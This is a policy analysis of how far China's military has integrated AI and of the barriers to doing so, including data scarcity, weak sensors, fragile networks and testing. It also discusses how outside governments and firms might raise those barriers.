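# Barriers to military AI in China, and whether outsiders can raise them

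## What does it mean for China's military to integrate and scale AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has four services: the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission, a small committee chaired by Xi Jinping that appoints senior officers directly, as Lee notes in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), a study of Chinese defence AI. The commission had seven members in 2022. After a run of purges, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were left in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

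The services recruit, train and equip forces, while five regional theatre commands do the fighting. The Eastern Theatre Command faces Taiwan. Three newer forces, for space, cyberspace and information support, also come directly under the commission, according to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Information Support Force matters a good deal for AI because it runs the networks that carry data for the rest of the military. It dates only from April 2024, when China dissolved the older Strategic Support Force.

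### Three phases at once

Chinese leaders describe military modernization as having three phases. Mechanization means modern machines, such as a destroyer with good engines and missiles. Informatization means networks, information systems and data, such as a data link that shows the destroyer's crew what a distant aircraft has found. Intelligentization means building AI and related technologies into the whole force. One example is software that sorts through the contacts found by the ship and the aircraft and proposes which to shoot at first.

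The PLA is trying to pursue the three phases at the same time. Its official goal for 2027, the centenary of its founding, is to "accelerate the integrated development" of all three. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, reads this as a decision not to pursue them in sequence. By 2035 China wants to have "basically" completed the modernization of its armed forces, and by 2049 it wants a "world-class" military, which most readers take to mean one on a par with America's.

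A goal of accelerating is hard to fail, and China has not published the significant requirements behind its 2027 goal. The Department of War interprets it to mean that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. That may be right, but it is a judgement about war plans, and nobody outside China has seen an AI target with a number and a date. Xi himself sounded unhurried in a July 2026 speech to the Politburo. According to China Military's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he repeated the 2027 goals but called for an intelligent military system to emerge "gradually", with rigorous combat-oriented testing along the way. The national five-year plan that runs to 2030 also includes an intelligentized military system and the development of data resources, both for the first time in a five-year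 plan under Xi, according to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*.

AI appeals to a military that considers itself behind because a change in technology offers a chance to pass the leader. The director of the commission's science and technology body called this "overtaking on the curve". Not all official statements are so optimistic. Lee notes that the government's 2019 defence white paper judged the gap with the world's best military technology to be still large and warned that it might widen.

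### Why the doctrine depends on connections

PLA theorists think of modern war as a fight between systems more than between ships, tanks or divisions. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea through two decades of Chinese textbooks, speeches and strategy papers. One 2013 strategy textbook called for precision strikes on an enemy's vital points, so that the whole system would "break down by linkage". Western analysts call this approach system destruction warfare. It targets command posts, communications networks and sensors, because even an air wing with all its aircraft intact can do little without radar data and orders.

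The PLA's concept for carrying this out is multi-domain precision warfare, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021 and which the PLA now treats as its core operational concept. The idea is to join sensors, communications and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace into one network, use AI and large amounts of data to find the weak points in an opponent's system, and strike them. In Stokes's simpler account, American forces are powerful because they are networked, but networking makes them dependent on one another, so an attacker can target the links between them. In a war, those links would shift by the hour. Finding them would mean collecting and sifting more information than human staffs can handle in time, which is why the concept relies on AI.

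AI depends on the sensors, networks and weapons around it. Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target, through deciding and striking, to checking the result a kill chain. An AI program usually handles only one or two steps in it. The program gets images from one unit's sensor over another unit's network, and passes its answer to a third unit's weapon. If the network is slow or patchy, even a good program is of little use. The Department of War says the PLA's network of command, communications and sensors largely determines how far the PLA can reach and how fast it can complete a long-range kill chain. Cozad and colleagues treat informatization as the baseline for everything else in Chinese planning, and they found that the PLA ranked itself below the US military largely because it had made limited progress on informatization. They finished that research in December 2021, so it is better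 evidence of how these parts depend on each other than of where the PLA stands today.

To fight this way, the PLA must build the same kind of network that its own theorists consider the best target.

### One model, four stages

People use "adopting AI" to mean four different activities, and much of the confusion about Chinese military AI comes from treating them as the same. A model that recognises ships in satellite images can illustrate the differences.

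Inventing an AI system that recognizes ships in pictures is the easy part. A university laboratory gathers labelled pictures, trains a neural network on most of them, and uses the rest to test whether the network can tell a destroyer from a container ship. Civilian researchers in many countries build such systems, some to catch illegal fishing.

To buy AI, a PLA unit publishes a request for proposal (RFP), a public notice that invites suppliers to bid, and a company or institute offers its model. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices they read closely included many requests for technology to detect American naval vessels on and under the sea. Most of the notices involved fairly small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months. That is enough time to deliver a piece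 of software, but far too little to change how a fleet and a missile force work together.

Integration means making the model work with the sensors, networks, weapons, procedures and people around it, and this is where the difficulties begin. The images come from different satellites in different formats. Somebody has to match a ship in a picture with a radar contact and an intercepted radio signal, and decide what to do when the three conflict. A commander has to know how often the model mistakes a tanker for a carrier in different weather, and has to get the model's answer before it is out of date.

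A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how much that last requirement matters. A warship at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile a minute. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to get an image down from the satellite, 15 for an analyst to find the ship in it, and 20 for the report to go up through headquarters and down to a missile unit. After those 40 minutes, before the missile has launched, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square nautical miles. If an AI model finds the ship in one minute, the total falls to 26 minutes and the circle to about 530 square nautical miles. If headquarters also cuts its 20 minutes to 2, the circle shrinks to about 50. The change in reporting procedure saves more time than the model does, and no laboratory can supply it.

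Scaling means going from a trial in a few units to dependable use across the force. Every theatre command that might need an AI model must have it, along with computers to run it, operators who understand it and technicians who can fix it. Someone must retrain the model when the US Navy changes how its ships look or deploys decoys. Exercises must include it often enough that officers learn when to trust it and when to overrule it. A demonstration can succeed because top engineers are there to help, but a missile brigade will have to use the system without them.

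In this report, a barrier is anything that makes integration or scaling slower, more expensive or less effective. Barriers are hard to see from outside because most of the visible evidence comes from the early stages, so outsiders know far more about what the PLA wants than about what it can do. Researchers publish papers and units publish RFPs, but the PLA doesn't publish how often its missile brigades use a given program. And software, as Stokes observes, doesn't show up in satellite photographs the way a new aircraft does.

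### Who manages to adopt a new way of fighting

Two political scientists have given the most useful accounts of why some militaries get through the later stages and others don't.

Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, copying a major military innovation takes money and organisational change, including new career paths, new training and new ideas about what the force is for. Some powerful people usually lose out. Rich states adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, money is much less of an advantage and young organisations often do better than old ones. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which newer militant groups took up while some long-established ones never did. Aircraft carriers required both money and organisational change. Britain pioneered the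 carrier during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to fight with carriers in groups, and very few countries have managed it since.

Money is not an obvious problem for the PLA, since China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as party leader. Whether the PLA has the organisational capacity that Horowitz's theory requires is harder to judge. In February 2024 Stokes told a US congressional commission that the Strategic Support Force appeared to control most of the PLA's AI resources and authority, and two months later the party abolished it by decree. This probably shows both that the leadership can reorganise the military and that nobody working on AI in that force could plan ahead. But Horowitz is concerned with getting thousands of officers to work differently, which takes more than a new organisation chart. The theory's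 main weakness is that organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, so analysts may conclude that a military had it simply because it succeeded.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding draws on economic history to argue that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy than from inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it used machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If so, counting Chinese AI papers or ranking Chinese models overstates what the PLA will gain from them.

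But Ding's theory concerns whole economies over several decades, and a military may not need that much diffusion. A war over Taiwan might depend on whether a few well-trained units can keep a small number of kill chains working for a few weeks. The Department of War already thinks that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The PLA could do badly at spreading AI through its logistics depots and infantry brigades and still have the ship-finding model working in the units that need it. How much the PLA needs to scale AI depends on which war one has in mind, and people who disagree about whether the barriers are high often have different wars in mind.

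### What outsiders could do about it

China created most of its own barriers to military AI. Outsiders could try to raise them in four ways.

Outside governments can withhold inputs by banning the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking machines, or software and services, and by restricting investment and training. For the ship-recognition model, this means fewer processors to train and run it on.

Outsiders can make AI harder for the PLA to use in the field. If a navy deployed decoys, jammed satellite links, changed the outlines of its ships or stopped transmitting, the PLA would trust its model less, even though it still had it.

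Outsiders can adopt military AI faster themselves. If the US Navy gets its own AI working sooner, the PLA gains less relative advantage from the same level of integration, although integration itself is no harder.

Outsiders can also choose not to help. Legal bans cover only some of what flows to China, and the rest depends on people who are free to say no. A professor might decline a joint project on image recognition, for example, or a company might reconsider releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stokes notes that military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work, also targets technology developed with foreign research partners.

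Probasco and colleagues include the first three routes in their recommendations. They want Washington to invest in deception and counter-sensing, reform its own defence purchasing, and avoid relaxing its controls on chips.

No single actor controls all four. The United States writes the most important export rules and has the forces that the PLA measures itself against. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have companies that make chips or the equipment for making them. Taiwan does too, so it can withhold parts, and as the PLA's most likely target it can also put out decoys. Japan and the Philippines would have their own reasons to confuse Chinese sensors. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge, and they have to consider shareholders, students and scientific norms as well as governments.

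The aim of deliberately holding back Chinese military AI predates the current chip controls. In 2020 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published a study of 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and Chinese academics. The articles pointed to three obstacles: limited access to data, staff who lacked security clearances and technical literacy, and a shortage of high-end processors. CSET recommended that the United States constrain the PLA's access to "data, personnel, and critical advanced semiconductors".

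Fifty-eight articles is a small sample, and engineers everywhere write that they are short of data and computers. These Chinese authors also tended to overrate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections, so they may have been too pessimistic about China's. Still, they were complaining about processors two years before the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, which suggests that the controls affected an area that was already weak.

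CSET also recommended avoiding arms racing and talking to China about the risk of escalation. These are somewhat in tension with the first recommendation. The Chinese experts often cited the gap with the United States as the reason to spend more on AI, so a policy that keeps the gap wide also preserves their best argument for that spending.

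## How far has the Chinese military got with AI?

The PLA is using AI, mostly for routine jobs. Public evidence of everyday use is strongest for warehouses and training, and weakest for the kill chain, where Chinese doctrine needs AI most. The two broadest recent studies come from CSET and from RAND, an American research organisation. CSET's main evidence stops in December 2024 and RAND's in July 2025, so outsiders are partly guessing about what has happened since.

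### Ranking the evidence

Claims about Chinese military AI often mix evidence of very different strength. For the ship-recognition model, an outsider might see any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. A published idea: an engineer writes a paper about finding ships in satellite images.
2. A request: a naval unit wants such a model and has some money, but may never get one that works.
3. A contract: a supplier wins the job, so somebody will build something.
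4. A demonstration: the model finds ships on a day that the organisers chose.
5. A fielded system: an ordinary unit has the model and uses it without the engineers in the room.
6. Use at scale: many units depend on it, including in exercises where things go wrong.

In every country, plenty of military software is demonstrated but never fielded. Secrecy makes the PLA's progress harder to judge, because the PLA has more reason to hide a working targeting system than a paper about one. If there is no evidence that a system has been fielded, the PLA may not have fielded it, or may be keeping it secret.

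### What PLA authors write

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on 16 journals, some published by PLA organisations and others in which PLA researchers often publish. The researchers added journals to the list as they worked, and also searched official news outlets such as *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper.

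The research covers nearly every step of the kill chain. Chinese engineers are working on recognising radar jamming, classifying groups of aircraft, tracking ships, guiding missiles and judging whether an approaching drone is an attacker or a decoy. *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains. In one, two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command proposed that headquarters stop assigning weapons to targets in advance. Headquarters would instead issue a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons and assign the strikes.

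Wang and colleagues then looked for signs that units were doing any of this. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics information, and many stories about AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of faster decision loops and of drones or software agents that coordinate with one another.

PLA researchers write far more about weapons than about logistics, while the reported uses are mostly in logistics and training. One likely reason is that AI is easier to use in a warehouse, where no enemy is hiding or jamming the scanners. The difference may also reflect publicity, because official media cover AI in logistics in a depth that they rarely allow for weapons. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of what the PLA has publicised than of what it has. Wang and colleagues had only abstracts or summaries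 for some articles, and the articles were too new for citation counts to help show which mattered.

Chinese authors also complain in print about poor data, weak testing and officers who don't understand AI. These complaints probably identify real problems, but they are a poor guide to how large the problems are or whether the PLA has since fixed them. Self-criticism is an established genre in the PLA and serves purposes besides reporting problems. An engineer who writes that data is scarce is also explaining why the laboratory needs a bigger budget. An officer who says commanders must learn about AI is repeating what the leadership already says, at little risk, and may mainly want readers to train harder.

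### What PLA units ask for

The requests for proposal that Probasco and colleagues studied, which average about 12 a day, provide evidence from closer to actual units. The researchers found them by searching a larger collection of procurement documents for AI keywords. They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to help judge which documents qualified and to translate them. They then checked a sample of the model's work and read a large subset of the documents.

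The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly. They excluded medical systems but included anything that might involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that might run it, and data collection or labelling. The 9,000 notices therefore include virtual-reality platforms and factory robotics. They also include some notices about tracking satellites in which "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics. Because the categories overlap so much, the researchers didn't try to count how many notices concerned each military task.

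PLA units requested AI decision support systems for commanders, which sort information and propose options. One was meant to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and another to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests related to targeting were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing the damage after a strike.

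For use at sea, units asked for data fusion, which means combining readings from different sensors into one picture of where the ships are. They also wanted AI to pick out submarines in sonar recordings and to predict water temperature, which affects sonar. For space, they wanted to work out satellites' orbits and probable capabilities. Many other requests were for ordinary tasks, such as forecasting fog or learning the normal patterns of shipping traffic. One base security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras.

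Probasco and colleagues suggest that the small budgets and short schedules point to experiments, and that the PLA may expect little from each one. They are probably right about these notices. But the PLA publishes them largely to reach companies new to defence work, and the collection contains nothing classified and no major weapons systems. A sample like this would be full of small, short projects even if state-owned arms makers were building a huge AI command system under secret contracts. The notices are good evidence that the PLA experiments a great deal, but they can't rule out larger projects.

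The notices also don't show that the experiments worked, as Probasco and colleagues say. Other researchers can't easily check the details, because the notices are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually. Contract awards would at least confirm that a supplier got the work, but they wouldn't show whether the product was any good either.

### What the PLA has shown

China held a large military parade on 3 September 2025, and official media emphasized its "unmanned intelligent forces". Shortly beforehand, the defence ministry and the main state news outlets published articles whose headlines praised the high degree of intelligentization on display. According to Wang and colleagues, the *People's Daily* article gave three examples: unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment. Only the first concerns combat, and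 although a parade can prove that a drone exists, observers cannot assess its software by watching.

Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, had tested swarm-control software on real drones, according to Wang and colleagues. A single operator could control more than 200 drones as they flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. The test came too late for the main review, and it means that multi-agent collaboration has moved beyond theory. However, this was a trial run by researchers, and the broadcaster's job includes making the PLA look good. A combat unit would have to do the same thing against jamming.

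The Department of War judged the AI features that Chinese industry advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow to be either aspirational or modest and narrow. The exhibits included a model of a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter meant to direct drone wingmen, and aircraft with payload modules for launching drone swarms. The department said that other developmental drones, marketed as using AI to navigate and coordinate, generally still needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

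That assessment deserves a good deal of weight. American officials have classified intelligence, and because they ask Congress for money to counter China, they have more reason to exaggerate a Chinese capability than to call it modest. Their incentives are more mixed than usual in this edition, though, because its preface also stresses improving relations with Beijing. Companies go to airshows to sell, so they may leave out their most sensitive products and oversell the rest. The report came out in December 2025 and mainly covers 2024, so it is already old for a field moving this quickly.

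### What units appear to use

The clearest claims of routine AI use concern supplies. Wang and colleagues report that provincial units of the Army, Navy and Air Force all say they use AI to manage warehouses and are moving toward full automation. But researchers at the logistics force's engineering university wrote in 2025 that AI could not yet optimise the delivery of supplies to troops in battle, partly because the algorithms were unreliable.

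In a narrower example, Defense Tech Insights (2026) relays state media reports from May 2025 that the PLA Navy had made its first operational use of an AI-assisted system for emergency degaussing, which reduces a ship's magnetic field so that magnetic mines are less likely to detect it. The reports claimed an efficiency gain of about 60 percent. The story is plausible because the task is well defined and the crew can measure the result. The figure is less useful because it comes from state media and "efficiency" could mean time, labour or something else.

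The public evidence that comes closest to the ship-recognition model concerns satellites. The Department of War lists automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites among the technologies that the PLA is "investing in and fielding", a phrase that could describe a system in development or one already in service. The department is more definite about the growth of the satellite fleet, although its figures don't quite fit together. It counts more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024 and more than 500 "capable" of such work after that year's launches, but only 67 launches that year. The two totals may use different definitions. Either way, the PLA has many more images to search than it had in 2018, which gives it a strong reason to automate the work.

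Hackers have probably gone furthest in using AI in real operations. The Department of War says that by 2024 Chinese state-affiliated hackers were using it to scout networks, help trick people into giving up access and refine their commands. It doesn't say how many of them belonged to the PLA. Hacking is an easy place to start using AI because one person can use a chatbot without connecting it to a radar or a missile brigade.

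Evidence from exercises is scarcer. The Department of War reports that a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance during a large exercise around Taiwan in October 2024, a first for an exercise aimed at the island. The report doesn't mention AI in its account of the exercise, but the missile force got practice using its own reconnaissance drones, and AI for finding targets would need that kind of link between sensors and missile units.

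The newest reporting is mostly about research. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report from July 2026, describes Chinese researchers using leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. The report gives some information about how they build these systems, but it doesn't show that any unit has received one. None of these sources documents a kill-chain AI in dependable use across many PLA units.

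### Moving fast, or still experimenting?

The best argument that the PLA is moving fast rests on the age of the evidence and the number of projects. A unit that posted a request in December 2024 with a six-month deadline could have had its software by June 2025, leaving time for three more six-month rounds by December 2026. Even if most of the projects failed, thousands of cheap attempts could leave the PLA with dozens of useful tools and a good idea of what doesn't work.

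Those tools would also have more to work with, because China has been adding satellites quickly and its drone industry can supply large swarms. The Information Support Force has had its own engineering university since June 2025, with courses in big data and data links. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon as saying that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the best American language models during 2024, and that military-civil fusion gave the PLA an opportunity to use their work. On this view, the warehouse stories are only what censors allow people to see, and the first clear evidence of AI in Chinese kill chains might come in a war.

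Defense Tech Insights argues for a milder version, that in 2025 the PLA moved beyond pilot projects and integrated AI in a series of small steps. Its examples include state media reports like the one on degaussing, so it supports little beyond the claim that AI is spreading through narrow technical tasks.

People who think the PLA is still experimenting can point to very different observers who reached broadly similar conclusions. American officials with access to classified information saw modest, narrow AI. RAND's researchers, reading Chinese publications, found no concrete applications for the most ambitious ideas. CSET's researchers found what looked like prototypes. Chinese engineers were still publishing on basic swarm problems in 2025, such as how drones should plan their paths and hold formation, which suggests they hadn't solved them. The PLA also likes to show off new weapons, so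 if it had a dependable AI kill chain, it would have some reason to let Washington know in order to deter it.

The PLA might prefer surprise to deterrence, which weakens that last point. The observers' agreement also counts for less because they were all describing roughly the same period. But the argument for rapid progress has a larger gap, because it assumes that projects succeeded after the period covered by public evidence and that the PLA connected their results to one another.

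The Chinese military (PLA) probably starts AI projects quickly, uses some of them in logistics, training and cyber operations, and perhaps uses more to sort satellite images. Evidence up to mid-2025 suggests that it was still experimenting with AI in kill chains, but that conclusion becomes less certain with each month that passes without newer evidence.

Some of that evidence could become public. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking field tests, exercises and deployments to see which published ideas reach the force. Repeat orders would also be worth tracking. If several theatre commands bought the same targeting software in larger quantities, with money for training and repairs, that would be stronger evidence of scaling than many more requests for prototypes.

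## Does it have the data, networks and tests that AI needs?

Chinese specialists have described in some detail why military AI that works in a laboratory may not work in the field. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future warfare, 59 of which discuss obstacles. (This is a different CSET study from the 58-article one of 2020.) The specialists complained about poor data, mediocre sensors, fragile communications, AI that nobody could fully trust, and a shortage of standards and tests. Most of them thought the United States was ahead.

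Those articles are now four to seven years old. All were written before the Information Support Force existed, and nearly all before ChatGPT, so they record what worried Chinese engineers at the time. Some of the complaints are more out of date than others.

PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state. The authors were writing for Chinese colleagues, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But civilian academics may not know what the PLA has, and officers who know may not be free to write about it. Bresnick stresses that he studied perceptions, and he does not claim that anyone in power shares them.

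Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of weakness even when the author admitted none, because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career. That is reasonable, but it could overstate the PLA's problems, since some recommendations may be little more than bids for funding. Censorship could have the opposite effect, as it may have kept the worst problems out of journals.

### Data from a peacetime military

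An AI model learns from examples, and it performs badly when they are few or differ from the data it later has to process. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still wrote some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Paper records can't be used for training until they are digitised. Other authors said that the PLA kept poor track of the data it did have, so other units and suppliers couldn't see what was available. If the Air Force had years of radar recordings of foreign warships, for example, the Navy's ship-recognition team could use them only if it knew they existed, had permission to see them and could read the format.

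The complaint about paper is probably the most out of date. Wong's *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions* cites a *PLA Daily* report that a naval training unit was building a team of data experts. During one exercise, the unit quickly analysed thousands of combat data points and gave ships a report. New regulations also provide for using data from troop experiments and combat training in military theory, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*. ISDP's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* explains that the creation of the Information Support Force put data integration at the centre of joint operations.

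The PLA now has people whose job is to fix this, but Wang and colleagues found that researchers were still describing real-world data as scarce and poorly integrated in 2025. A report given to some ships after an exercise is useful, but much less so than a labelled archive that all four services can use to train AI.

Better filing also cannot supply data that never existed. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has no combat recordings from its modern radars, ships and missiles. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, three CSET researchers, Bresnick among them, still said in March 2026 that the PLA lacks many of the datasets needed for military AI, including classified imagery.

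Exercises are the obvious substitute for combat data, but the Chinese experts whose articles Bresnick reviewed said that exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real combat. If the "enemy" follows a script, a model trained on the results learns that script, along with any embellishments in the units' reports.

Newer evidence about exercises is mixed. The US Army's training command, T2COM (2026), says the PLA's training centres and mock enemy units are making its training increasingly realistic and challenging. T2COM has some reason to assume a capable opponent, because it prepares American soldiers for a hard fight, but its description also fits the large joint exercise that the PLA held near Taiwan in December 2025. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025) found very few articles on joint training, in which several services practise together, and took this as a sign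 of how little the PLA does. That is weak evidence, because the PLA may do joint training without publicising it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* is more persuasive, because it reports that the PLA was still calling for a regular system of joint training, which it would hardly do if it already had one. Exercises have probably become more realistic, but data on the services working together remains thin, and a kill chain that runs from a satellite through a headquarters to a missile brigade needs that data.

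Even a war would not solve the problem completely, because someone would still have to label what the sensors recorded. Anyone can confirm that a photograph shows a cat, but an analyst may never learn whether a radar contact that disappeared at night was a destroyer, a decoy or a fishing boat. Chinese authors pointed out that confusion and deception in battle make such labels unreliable. An enemy who fools the sensor also corrupts the training data, and a model trained on it may repeat the mistake with more confidence.

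### What 608 pictures can do

One example of thin data is a Chinese dataset of warship images that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found online in August 2023. It was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese name for the American Aegis combat system. It contained 608 pictures of American and allied warships, mostly from news outlets, military websites and Google Earth, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers.

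Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a popular off-the-shelf detection model on these pictures. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the right objects and flagging fewer wrong ones. The model scored 0.926 on pictures held back from the same dataset, but 0.45 on a computer-generated scene they built of an American destroyer in moderate seas, viewed from many angles. In that scene, it found only 26 percent of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. It found 18 percent from nearly overhead, roughly the view from a satellite.

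Outsiders don't know who made the dataset. Gupta and colleagues think it probably came from ShanghaiTech University, but its creator could have been a naval computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defence company. It therefore doesn't show how good the PLA's best work is. The test ship was also computer-generated, so the graphics may have caused part of the drop. Still, the score of 0.926 would have looked excellent in a bid for a contract, even though a missile brigade could have learned almost nothing from it.

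The experiment also gives the PLA some reason for optimism. Gupta and colleagues were impressed by how well the model did with only a few hundred scraped pictures, and they argued that adding a small set of real images and using modern training methods could make it powerful. The PLA can collect such images in peacetime, because American destroyers sail past China and Chinese satellites fly over them, but it can't collect examples of how an American admiral behaves during a war. Data scarcity is therefore a moderate problem for software that recognises objects and a severe one for software that advises commanders.

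Data is harder to collect below the sea's surface. Wang and colleagues found authors naming underwater sensing as an area with limited sensors and few datasets. The PLA is working on this, and Probasco and colleagues found requests to map normal underwater noise and salinity and to store the large amounts of data involved. This work is slow, but it can be done in peacetime.

### Can the PLA make up the missing data?

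Chinese researchers often propose using synthetic data, meaning artificial examples generated by a simulator or another AI model. A simulator can show the same destroyer in fog, at dusk and from many angles. Nouwens (2025) notes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that better simulation would train troops who have never fought and supply training data for an eventual "command brain", an AI system to help direct operations. The PLA also hopes that language models will produce realistic simulations and training scenarios more cheaply, according to Defense One (2025).

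How well simulation works depends on how well a simulator's builders understand what they are simulating. Physicists know how radar waves bounce off steel, so artificial radar images can be quite good. But the builders don't know how the US Navy would fight over Taiwan, and the Navy may not know either. A model trained on ten million simulated battles would still be learning from the builders' guesses.

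Chinese researchers have also warned of "model collapse", according to Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* (2026). This happens when developers repeatedly retrain models on the models' own output. With each generation the output becomes more uniform and more biased, and rare cases, which matter a great deal in war, tend to disappear early. The danger comes from careless recycling and doesn't apply to all synthetic data. Adding fresh real examples in each round helps prevent it, but the PLA is short of them.

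Several Chinese teams have used American language models. One, at the North University of China, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate synthetic training examples for a program to monitor social media, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. This is a sensible use because language models are trained on a great deal of social media, but they are not trained on classified data such as the radar signature of a new American frigate.

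Another remedy is to train models on small samples. In transfer learning, engineers start with a model that has learned edges, shapes and textures from millions of ordinary photographs, then adjust it with a few hundred pictures of warships. Wang and colleagues found PLA-linked researchers fine-tuning models on small samples and using models with fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Others in Bresnick's collection wanted to add human knowledge directly by giving the software a structured map of facts, such as which radar belongs on which ship. These methods work well when the new task resembles an old one, so they should help the PLA recognise a modified destroyer, but they will help much less when an enemy does something new.

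### Sensors, links and 59 percent

Good training data won't help an AI system if its sensors supply poor data in use. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China made many kinds of sensor, but that their quality was well below that of the best foreign ones. Other writers in Bresnick's collection complained about underwater sensors and the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. Some proposed using large numbers of sensors to make up for low quality. China has done this in orbit by quickly expanding its fleet of surveillance satellites, but satellites are poor at detecting submerged submarines.

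Besides data fusion, Probasco and colleagues found that PLA units had requested AI to strengthen weak signals from single sensors. Such software can get more out of existing sensors, but it can't reveal a ship that they never detected.

The data then has to be sent over links with limited bandwidth, which is the amount a link can carry each second. A one-gigabyte satellite image takes more than an hour to cross a link that carries two megabits a second. In that time, a warship at 30 knots travels over 30 nautical miles. Chinese authors worried especially about drone video, which uses a lot of bandwidth. They also complained that old data links were expensive and fragile, and said that information often stayed on the aircraft or ship that had collected it because sending it to a processing centre in real time was "impossible".

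Incompatible systems add another delay. Probasco and colleagues point to differences in hardware and message formats between platforms, and to the need to add or remove participants during an operation while an enemy tries to jam their communications. For example, an aircraft might report a contact as "probably a destroyer, 60 percent" to a ship whose older system has no field for probability. The ship might receive only "destroyer", and an AI model that combines this with other reports would then treat the identification as certain.

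These complaints still seem to hold. Wang and colleagues found papers from 2024 and 2025 on bandwidth, latency and interference. They also found PLA authors who wanted AI to connect intelligence systems that still worked separately. In the 2023 and 2024 requests, units asked companies for ways to move data between networks. Defense One describes a Chinese "network information system" that uses AI and cloud computing to merge data from operational units, so the PLA has a plan. There is much less public evidence about how that system performs when jammed.

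Some of the writers Bresnick cites recommended 5G. It has high bandwidth and should work well at a base or along the Chinese coast, but it needs base stations, which are scarce in the middle of the Philippine Sea. Others preferred networks that reorganise themselves when a drone or relay disappears. These cope better with losses, but they are more complex than a simple remote-control link because the drones in a swarm must keep sharing data with one another. Sending less data may be the most promising remedy. If a satellite runs the ship-recognition model itself, it can transmit a position and a few details instead of the whole image. However, headquarters then can't check the image for mistakes, such as a tanker identified as an aircraft carrier. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether greater autonomy reduces the PLA's need for constant, heavy data traffic.

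One excellent component helps less than people expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a kill chain has five links: finding a ship, identifying it, sending the report, deciding to strike, and hitting the target. If each link works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A new AI model that raises identification to 99 percent would raise the chain's success rate to only 65 percent, and a perfect model would raise it to 66 percent. For the whole chain to work 90 percent of the time, every link would have to work about 98 percent of the time.

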